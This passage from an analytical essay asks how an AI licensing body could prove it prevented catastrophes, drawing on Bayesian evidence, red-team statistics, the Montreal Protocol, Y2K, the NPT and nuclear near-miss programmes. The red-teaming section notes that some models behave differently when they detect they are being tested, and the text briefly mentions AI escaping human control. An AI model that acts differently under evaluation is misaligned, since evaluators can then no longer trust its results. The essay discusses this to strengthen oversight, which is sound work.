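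For some systems this saving is enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that relatively high prior confidence in a self-driving vehicle could reduce the failure-free test driving needed to a feasible amount. But a fleet can drive many miles in a month, while a year without a catastrophe takes a year to observe. The initial 90% would also have to come from other evidence, such as how reliably the inspectors find violations.

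Early versions of conservative Bayesian inference dealt only with records without failures. They suited nuclear protection systems, where any failure is serious. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that AI systems do fail in operation and extends the method to records that include failures. The extended method is more relevant to a licensing body, which would see many minor failures even in a decade without a catastrophe.

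### When a clean evaluation is evidence

Before granting a licence, the body would want to test the system. In a typical red-team evaluation, testers send an AI model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and count how many succeed. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what testers can conclude when none do.

Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with one that gives them half as often. The likelihood ratio has the same form as the one for quiet years, with prompts in place of years. The results below use 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. The middle column converts Kaur's figures from bits into ratios.

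| Harm rate of the worse model | How strongly 520 clean prompts favour the safer model | Clean prompts needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 to 1 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 | 460,514 |

A clean result can be strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for a harm that appears in one answer in a hundred but far too few for one that appears in one in ten thousand. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum. Even with that many, a clean result can't shift the odds by a factor of two for harm rates below about 0.0014%.

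Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The harm rates are assumptions, since few published estimates exist. Kaur argues that current evidence doesn't rule out a given kind of catastrophic misuse falling below the 0.0014% line, but doesn't claim that any particular kind does.

Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure would be. With 520 prompts, this happens when the harm rate is above 0.13%, because harm is then common enough that its absence is surprising. For a body that claims to halve the risk of catastrophe, the same formula puts the threshold for a ten-year record at a baseline risk of about 7% a year. Neither outcome would settle much at a baseline of 2%, where ten quiet years would favour the claim by only 1.1 to 1 and one catastrophe during the decade would count against it by about 1.8 to 1.

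Unlike the director, testers can design a better test. Kaur gives the example of a skilled team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One full attempt by this team is nine times as likely to fail if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. Getting equally strong evidence from fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts. But if the team broke safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure would be no evidence of which kind it had faced.

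To measure how well its attack works, a team has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack works on them. Testers could check the licensing body's inspectors in a similar way with seeded tests, in which they plant violations and see whether the inspectors find them.

Even in a large and well-designed test, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. The test prompts may also differ from what users and attackers will send. Without some reason to think the two are alike, a clean result gives no upper bound on the harm a model will do in use.

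### When the risk changes every year

The calculations about quiet years so far all assume that the yearly risk stays the same. This is a poor assumption for AI, because the systems the body licenses in 2039 will be able to do things that those of 2030 could not. Littlewood and Strigini describe their prediction techniques as sophisticated forms of extrapolation, and warn that predictions from past failures work only if the process that produced the failures stays similar.

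Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline risk is 0.1% in 2030 and doubles every year, reaching 13% in 2037, 26% in 2038 and 51% in 2039. Even with no institution, the chance of getting through the first eight years without a catastrophe is 77%. If the risk had stayed at 0.1%, the chance would have been 99%. Eight years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the constant risk as under the doubling one, so they are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were doubling, someone who concluded from the record at the end of 2037 that AI had proved safe would be about to enter a year with a 26% risk of catastrophe.

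An honest report would therefore have to state how many of the years without a catastrophe involved systems like the current ones. If capabilities changed so much that only the latest year was comparable, the exact formula behind the rule of three would exclude only annual risks above 95%. The institution also changes. If it loses its best inspectors or adopts better methods, its early record becomes weaker evidence of how well it works now.

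Engineers have some ways to use evidence about an old version of a system to support a new one. Littlewood and Strigini describe one, which is to change a trusted design as little as possible with each new version. A licensing body could similarly allow only small increases in capability from one licence to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises recent work that uses safe operation before a change to argue for safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption could be reasonable for a bug fix in a self-driving car, but when a developer makes a model more capable, the dispute is usually about whether the new version is at least as safe.

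The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with a small deployment and expands it as it builds up a record of safe operation. The body could attach such conditions to its licences. Staged release limits the damage when harm grows with the number of users, as it does for a car that occasionally misjudges a junction. It offers less protection against a system that could cause a catastrophe from a single laboratory.

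### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The example claim in the previous section counted incidents that kill more than 100,000 people, most of which would leave many survivors to record them. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to check the record. Anyone who does check it will therefore find that no such catastrophe has happened, however dangerous the world was, so it may seem that the record can't be evidence of anything.

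Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this argument for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow is the range of events that observers can't find in their past because those events would have prevented them from existing. In the simplest version of the model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 9%. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and his coauthors conclude that probability estimates based on historical records deserve no confidence for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

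In a well-known argument, Hut and Rees reasoned that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of being struck by cosmic rays at higher energies than any collider could reach. Ćirković and colleagues reply that anyone able to make this argument was bound to find the Earth intact.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. In one of his examples, a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher went looking for survivors. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100,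 that would be good evidence for the diet, even though in both cases the centenarians could only report having survived.

Thomas imagines two people to find out which case is closer to humanity's. Jack lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption, and Jill has watched Earth from Mars. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so the shadow hides no eruptions from her. She can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. But Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for this to affect anyone's estimate of volcanic risk.

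Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it answers the wrong question. Someone who already knew that the chance of an eruption was 50%, and that life had survived, should expect to find eruptions in only about 9% of past periods. But Jack knows the record and wants to work out the chance. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, while the frequency of eruptions in the record, given that survival, suggests a true rate higher than the observed one. Over a long record these effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate. Thomas says that considering only the upward correction is a form of base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how probable something was to begin with. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a related criticism using the example of a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes.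 It argues that the inhabitants can learn nothing about the risk from the colour that they don't already know from the historical record.

Thomas's conclusion depends on a principle that he expects some readers to dispute. He holds that, in ordinary situations, people should match their beliefs to known chances without first asking how the outcome affects the number of people who ever exist. Philosophers who start by imagining someone who doesn't yet know which person they are can get different results, because learning one's identity may then be evidence for a world with fewer people.

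Thomas's view seems the better one for the licensing body. The people who estimate the risk in 2030 already exist and can write their estimates down, like the young people whom the researcher picked at random. If they are alive in 2040, they will have learned something they could not have been sure of in 2030. The ordinary likelihood ratio measures how much. Ten more years of human survival favour a 1% yearly risk of extinction over a 10% risk by 2.6 to 1, but over a 2% risk by only 1.1 to 1.

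## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

An observer can't tell from ten years without a catastrophe how dangerous those years would have been if the licensing body hadn't existed, so that estimate has to come from other evidence. Scientists have simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. Critics of the Year 2000 repairs have compared countries that prepared with countries that mostly didn't, and political scientists have compared members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with nonmembers. All of them had advantages that someone judging an AI institution would lack.

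### Simulating a world without the treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are long-lived chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone there, which protects the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. It has phased out almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

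*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and emissions kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of global ozone was gone by 2020.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimate that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches plants, which then grow less and store less carbon. More carbon dioxide would stay in the air, which might add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. These ranges reflect different assumptions about how badly ultraviolet radiation harms plants. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and the earth science magazine *Eos* reports that they would add another 1.7°C by 2100, for a total of about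 2.5°C.

We have good reasons to trust the physical side of these estimates. Laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere both support the link between CFCs and ozone loss. Scientists can also measure the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which is an intermediate step between the treaty and the harm. Willi and colleagues use this amount as a proxy for ozone loss. If it falls after states cut production, scientists can tell that the treaty is working without waiting decades for skin cancer statistics. Modellers can also check their calculations against real losses, because the damage began before the treaty existed. Three scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985.

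The ozone hole also gave reason to be cautious about models, because hardly anyone had expected it. Willi and colleagues write that scientists in the 1970s expected noticeable ozone loss only in the middle of the 21st century. A simulation run in 1980 would presumably have understated how much ozone loss a treaty could prevent.

The assumption about emissions is the weaker part of the estimate. UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* reports that the 2021 study also assumed growth of 3% a year. The table below gives yearly CFC production as a multiple of the 1987 level. It is calculated by compounding growth from 1987 and does not come from either simulation.

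| Assumed growth per year | In 2020 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 28 |

If production had grown by 1% a year instead of 3%, it would have been about half as high in 2020 but only a ninth as high in 2100. The 2.5°C figure therefore depends on the growth rate far more than the 17% figure does. The damage would not shrink in proportion to production, because CFCs accumulate in the atmosphere. CFC-12, one of the main ones, stays there for about a century, so even constant production would have kept increasing the amount there for a long time.

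Eos points out that the scenario also assumes people never discover what CFCs do to ozone, even when the effects become obvious in the 2040s. It is hard to believe that nobody would have reacted. Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* reports that Paul Young, who led the 2021 study, hoped the world would never have reached the catastrophe his team simulated.

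People had started to react before the treaty. Willi and colleagues describe consumer boycotts in the 1970s and bans on CFCs as aerosol propellants in Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries. Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. But over the next decade, new uses and growth in old ones offset the reductions from the bans. So some cuts would have come without a treaty, but they might well have been too small.

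Downs and colleagues asked whether polluters were ready to cut voluntarily, and that dispute is about this assumption, not the chemistry. The simulations show how much harm a given quantity of CFCs would do, but not how much industry would have produced if diplomats had failed in 1987. The 2.5°C is the difference between the treaty and no response at all, and the treaty's own share of it is smaller by an unknown amount.

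Willi and colleagues also consider a counterfactual in which governments start replacing CFCs in 1975 with technology that was already available. The ozone hole would then have been smaller and recovered earlier. They say they are not criticising the path states took, since the science was still uncertain at the time. Even so, the treaty looks like a rescue or a delay depending on which counterfactual it is compared with. The licensing body could likewise choose a flattering or an unflattering comparison.

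A "world avoided" simulation for AI would have to predict what developers would build without licences and what those systems would do to the world. It would also need a measurable quantity comparable to stratospheric chlorine in the ozone simulations, and AI does not yet have one.

### Countries that spent little on the Year 2000 problem

Countries spent very different amounts on Year 2000 repairs, so no simulation was needed to ask whether the repairs were worth the money. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the spending, an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide, was wasted, though it accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems.

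Quiggin's main example is Italy, whose official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999. With months to go, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November, a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the new year. Italy came through the date change fine, as did small businesses and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it ("fix on failure"), and fully prepared only a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

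Defenders of the repairs answered that developing countries relied less on digital technology and could apply lessons learned elsewhere. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, made both points in a January 2000 interview with the US government's Office of International Information Programs. Quiggin thinks it is absurd to say that a rich country like Italy relied less on digital technology. He adds that if old mainframes and code from the 1970s were the problem, the least advanced of the countries that used computers widely should have suffered most.

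The second answer, that latecomers borrowed other people's work, is better supported. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with UN backing and World Bank money, reports that in 1996 experts put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut that cost to a few pennies. Early starters had also tested power plants, telephone systems and lifts to find out which devices were vulnerable, and shared the results. The center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, runs from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. Cheaper tools could explain a good part of that gap even if the countries did the same amount of repair.

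Umpleby (2001) offers an explanation for Italy in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*. When the Italian coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him that the problem had already been fixed. Multinational companies had apparently been working with them, and no one had told the government. If Umpleby is right, much of the repair work was done in Italy, so it isn't an example of a country that did nothing.

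Comparing two countries can badly understate what one country's spending achieved if the other copied its work. Suppose each would have suffered 100 serious failures if nobody anywhere had made repairs. The first spends heavily and has 5. The second waits, copies the first country's list of faulty devices, and has 8. Anyone comparing the two would credit the heavy spending with preventing 3 failures. In fact, it prevented 95 at home and made it possible for the second country to prevent most of the 92 it avoided.

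Quiggin replies that if copying worked so well, Australia should have copied too. This is hard to fault as advice to Australia, but not everyone could have followed it, because somebody had to do the first round of testing. The argument is much stronger against the last billion that Australia spent than against the worldwide effort as a whole.

Other evidence does suggest that people overestimated part of the danger. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, compares two estimates of the share of chips embedded in machinery that would fail. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put it at 2% to 3%. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%, which is at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still judged the spending justified, because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction look too risky.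 An institution can therefore be right to act on what it knows at the time, even if it turns out to have prevented little.

Quiggin also argues from the experience of 1999, when many organisations had already entered their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies almost twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But by the rule of three, if failures struck independently, seeing none in 1999 would be compatible with an average of up to about three for that year, and so with five or six for 2000. Whether the world could have tolerated that many critical failures depends on where they happened.

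The outcome data are poor as well. The Senate committee notes that companies and countries had no incentive to report problems. It also notes that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, declared no incidents on the official website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Nobody properly evaluated the work afterwards, either. Quiggin describes Australia's evaluation as a 17-page report that did not try to weigh costs against benefits. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K* and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

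A comparison across countries would be even less use to the licensing body. If any catastrophe would reach every country, members and excluded states will have the same record every year, so the comparison would show no effect even if the licences worked. Rates of smaller, local accidents could differ, but excluded states might also benefit from the body's work by using models it had inspected or copying its safety methods. An excluded government that pointed to its own accident-free decade without licences would be making the same argument as the one about Italy, and the founders would need to show how that country had benefited from the body's work.

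### Predictions of many nuclear powers

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful". By 1975, six or seven states had built or tested a nuclear device, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

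The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is one possible explanation for the gap. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. But Kennedy's advisers may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Several governments also gave up the idea because an ally promised to protect them or threatened to withdraw that protection. Even the treaty's admirers tend to credit other measures too. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Robert Einhorn lists the norm it created, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions alongside the treaty. Comparing a forecast of the total number of nuclear powers with the actual number doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

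Kennedy's forecast is also hard to use as a baseline because it was conditional on policy, and he didn't specify which policies would count as success. An old prediction can serve as a baseline only if the forecaster described the world in which it would come true.

Political scientists have therefore compared states inside the treaty with states outside it. Self-selection can make this comparison misleading, since a government that doesn't want the bomb gives up little by promising not to build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 states have little interest in nuclear weapons and a 1% chance each of seeking them in a given decade, while another 10 have dangerous rivals and a 40% chance each. If the 90 join the treaty and the 10 stay out, members will be 40 times less likely than non-members to seek the bomb, even if the treaty has no effect.

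The usual remedy is to compare members with outsiders that had seemed about equally inclined to join. In a 2016 study of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for the fact that states choose whether to commit, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a post from the Washington think tank CSIS, optimists like them argue that the treaty makes it easier to learn what other states are doing, which makes cheating less attractive. They also argue that the treaty works through domestic politics.

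Such an adjustment can only account for differences that researchers can measure, and it needs similar states both inside and outside the treaty. It would fail completely in the invented example, because no state with a dangerous rival joined. The real treaty offers more overlap. Iraq, for example, was a member while it ran a secret weapons programme. But nearly every state has now joined, and the few that never did include India, Pakistan and Israel, all of which have nuclear weapons.

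Another post, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports Fuhrmann and Lupu's tally of 13 quantitative studies. Six associate the treaty with less proliferation, and seven find mixed results or no significant relationship. Together the studies are weaker evidence than 13 separate experiments would be, because they all draw on the same history and the same few states that ever sought the bomb. The post's title raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", a statistical term meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind could not settle it.

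For the licensing body, selection would work the other way. The founders would presumably include the countries with the most advanced developers, so serious AI accidents would be more common among members than among excluded states, at least at first. A simple comparison of the two groups would make the body look harmful. Correcting for this would require comparing the founders with a state outside the body that had similar companies, chips, talent and wealth. Few such states would exist, and any that did might be unusual, such as a rival the founders had deliberately excluded.

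### How treaties perform on average

Someone who can't estimate the effect of one institution can look at how similar ones have done. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies that measured what treaties achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended.

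Hoffman and colleagues identify only one design choice that might make other treaties more effective, which is including an enforcement mechanism. This gives the licensing body some advantage, since it could refuse or withdraw a licence. They also find that successful treaties work more by socialising governments and spreading norms than through slow legal processes. This is a disadvantage for an exclusive body, because a state that never attends the meetings is harder to socialise.

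The review is most useful for choosing a starting belief. In the previous section's example, the observer began by giving the body a 50% chance of being effective, and ten quiet years raised that to 59%. If the observer had instead started at 20% because of the review, the same ten years would have raised it only to 26%. Both starting figures are invented. The review can't provide one, because an average effect across treaties doesn't show what share of them work.

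An average across treaties also can't show whether a particular treaty worked. Environmental treaties are among the kinds that mostly disappointed, yet they include the Montreal Protocol. Researchers have evaluated only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties, and many of the evaluations must have faced the same self-selection problem as the nuclear studies.

### Models of AI risk

No causal model of AI catastrophe has general support, but researchers have started to build models of smaller harms. One of the most detailed is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They model nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

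damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per successful attack

They first estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then estimate how each factor changes as AI systems score higher on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer draws values from these estimates many times to produce a range of possible damage.

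Modest increases in several factors can greatly increase expected damage, because the factors are multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage when they succeed. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 attackers, 12 attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $52 million, although no single factor has risen by more than half. Errors multiply too, so if each of the four estimates were twice the true value, the total would be 16 times the true value.

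For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the models indicate that the AI systems of the time increased the risk. The evidence behind this is thin, as Murray and colleagues admit. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed them and revised them. To produce many more estimates, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. Where the researchers could compare the two, the language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the humans' and expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

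They publish the numbers anyway so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. That would help the licensing body. A founder and an excluded state may never agree on whether AI is "dangerous", but they could discover that they agree on three factors and differ only on how many groups would attempt an attack.

The baseline in these models is a world without AI, but the licensing body needs one with AI and without licences. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of current safety practice, that developers who measure only capabilities can't know how much their safeguards reduce risk. To estimate the body's effect, a modeller would also have to estimate how licences change each factor. In the invented example, licences that kept half of the 120 attackers from getting a capable model would cut the damage from $52 million to $26 million, unless those attackers could get one from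 a developer in an excluded state.

Cyberattacks are also an easy case, because analysts can learn from many past attacks. A model of AI systems escaping human control would have no past catastrophes to draw on, and a baseline without AI would not help, because without AI that risk is zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method behind the cyber models. Applying it to loss of control would require relying even more heavily on expert judgement.

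### Forecasts that depend on policy

When the numbers have to come from judgement, an institution can ask experts for them directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

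These three figures have the form that the licensing body needs, because they include the experts' estimates of the yearly risk with and without a policy. The difference, 1.1 percentage points, is the reduction they think the policy would achieve. Unfortunately, we can hardly check this estimate against events. It would take about 200 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favor a yearly risk of 0.4% over one of 1.5% by ten to one. There is also reason to be cautious about the experts' foresight. The median expert expected AI to reach that level of skill in 2030 or later, but tests connected with the study suggested that a model had already reached it in 2025.

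Conditional forecasts can mislead even when the forecasters are excellent. States are more likely to create a licensing body if AI has already frightened them, so news that the body exists is also news that the world is dangerous. Suppose that AI has an even chance of turning out alarming or fairly harmless, and that the body halves the risk in both cases:

| | Chance that states create the body | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it |
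|---|---|---|---|
| AI is alarming | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| AI is fairly harmless | 20% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who believes all this should put the yearly risk at about 1.6% if states create the body and about 1.0% if they don't. A reader who took the difference as the body's effect would conclude that it makes the world more dangerous. The forecasting question has to hold everything constant except the decision to create the body. For example, an evaluator could ask what the risk would be if the founding treaty had failed by one vote on a named day and nothing else about the world that day had been different.

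### Using recorded forecasts as a baseline

Before it starts work, the licensing body could collect such forecasts for three scenarios, one with no licensing body, one with an inclusive body and one with the exclusive body. It should ask about catastrophe and about events common enough to count within a few years. In this invented example, the panel made its forecasts in 2029, and the last column shows what happened.

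| Events from 2030 to 2034 | No body | Inclusive body | Exclusive body | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs without outside inspection | 40 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Excluded states that start a frontier AI programme | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| AI accidents that kill more than 100 people | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The founders could use this table to argue that they had prevented about 29 uninspected training runs and four deadly accidents. An excluded state could reply that the same panel expected an inclusive body to leave fewer runs uninspected and provoke fewer rival programmes. Neither side could change the forecasts after seeing the results. They would be arguing about one accident and four new programmes, which is more useful than arguing about whether the danger was ever real.

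The results test only the forecasts for the arrangement that states actually chose. For example, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted from September 1999 that the Year 2000 problem would cause few serious disruptions, and it was right. But its forecast was for a world in which people had made the repairs, so its success did not confirm the Center's claim that the world would have suffered badly without them. The Australian Treasury had also been calm in advance. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, it thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers, partly because firms knew the date and could plan around it. The quiet New Year's Day was consistent with both forecasts, so it could not show which explanation was correct.

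The body could partly test the other columns by varying its own rules at random. Each year, it could draw lots to decide which licensed companies receive extra inspections, and ask the panel beforehand how many safety breaches each group will commit. It could then compare both forecasts with the actual number of breaches. To count them, it would need an audit that treated both groups alike, because the extra inspections would otherwise uncover more breaches and make the companies that received them look worse.

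A panel that did well on many such questions would deserve more trust when it estimated what would happen without the body. That trust should still be limited, because predicting the effect of a few more inspections is much easier than predicting how governments and companies would behave with no licences. The body also couldn't safely use the method on its most important rules, because that would mean randomly switching off the main protection against a catastrophe.

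## Counting near misses

Near misses, meaning dangerous failures that stop short of catastrophe, happen more often than catastrophes, so counting them can reveal a change in risk much sooner than counting years without a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 100 dangerous failures becomes a catastrophe. If the licensing body cuts these failures from two a year to one, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from about 2% to about 1%. It would take 227 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower risk by ten to one, but counting dangerous failures would provide equally strong evidence in seven or eight years on average.

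The number of near misses tracks the risk of catastrophe only if the share of failures that become catastrophes stays the same. If the institution halved the number of failures but the remaining ones were twice as likely to become catastrophes, the count would fall while the risk stayed the same. An analyst therefore has to estimate how close each near miss came to catastrophe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has made such estimates since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event in which some but not all of the barriers against a catastrophe failed. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, says that a review committee asked for this kind of analysis in 1978. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

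### From an event report to a probability

Near-miss counts are based on reports that nuclear plants must file by law. A plant must report when a safety function fails or degrades, or when the plant departs from the terms of its licence, even if no one was in danger. Sattison notes that NRC inspectors work at every plant and would readily notice a missing report. Penalties are severe, and he calls compliance "virtually absolute".

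NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the next steps. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares each report with a list of criteria, such as an emergency shutdown with complications or the failure of a backup cooling system. About 85% of the reports meet none of the criteria and are dropped.

An analyst looks more closely at each remaining event and, if a simple calculation isn't enough, places it on an event tree, a branching diagram that starts with a disturbance such as the loss of grid power. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and each path ends either in a safe state or in core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

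Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when the grid goes down. If both fail, the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. NRC calls the probability of core damage, given that the grid has gone down, the conditional core damage probability. With both generators available at the start, it is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 9 × 10⁻⁵. If one is already out of service, it is 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 × 10⁻³, about 33 times as high. These numbers are invented, and real trees have many more branches.

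In this calculation, analysts give the second generator its ordinary 3% chance of failing even if it ran perfectly on the day. If they treated everything that worked as certain to work, they would give every accident that didn't happen a probability of zero. A similar event occurred in February 1996, when the Catawba 2 reactor lost its outside power while a diesel generator was out for maintenance. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 × 10⁻³.

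Routine tests reveal many faults that would have stopped a system from working in an emergency. NRC then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If the grid had a 1% chance of failing during those months, the missing generator in the example would have raised the probability from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Analysts also look for other faults that overlapped with it at the same plant, because two broken systems can be far more dangerous together than separately. This search goes back a year at most, and it can miss smaller failures that plants don't have to report.

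NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives names to three levels:

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Name |
|---|---|
| At least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | Precursor |
| At least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) | Important precursor |
| At least 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | Significant precursor |

The lowest threshold can be higher when a reactor shuts down in an emergency, because NRC wants to leave out routine shutdowns. For example, a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024. The estimated probability of core damage was 6 × 10⁻⁶, but the threshold for that plant was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

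### What the programme has found

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), there were 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and analysts studied the other 24. They found nine precursors, and an inspection led them to a tenth, for which the plant had filed no event report. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment.

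The number of reports is a poor indicator of the number of precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists 253 reports and six precursors for 2018. By 2024, the number of reports had fallen by about a third, but the number of precursors had risen to ten.

The last significant precursor through 2024 was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in February 2002. Inspectors found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the emergency cooling system had faults that might have stopped it working properly in an accident. NRC estimated that together these problems raised the probability of core damage by 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June 2026, so even a programme with more than 40 years of practice needs months to turn a year of events into a count.

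The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress and uses their number in one of the indicators of its own performance. A regulator is therefore already accounting for its prevention work without waiting for a disaster, as the licensing body's director would like to do.

NRC tests whether precursors have become more or less common per year of reactor operation. It found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate between 2015 and 2024. The rate fell at one of the two American reactor types and did not rise significantly in any group. NRC concludes that its oversight remains effective.

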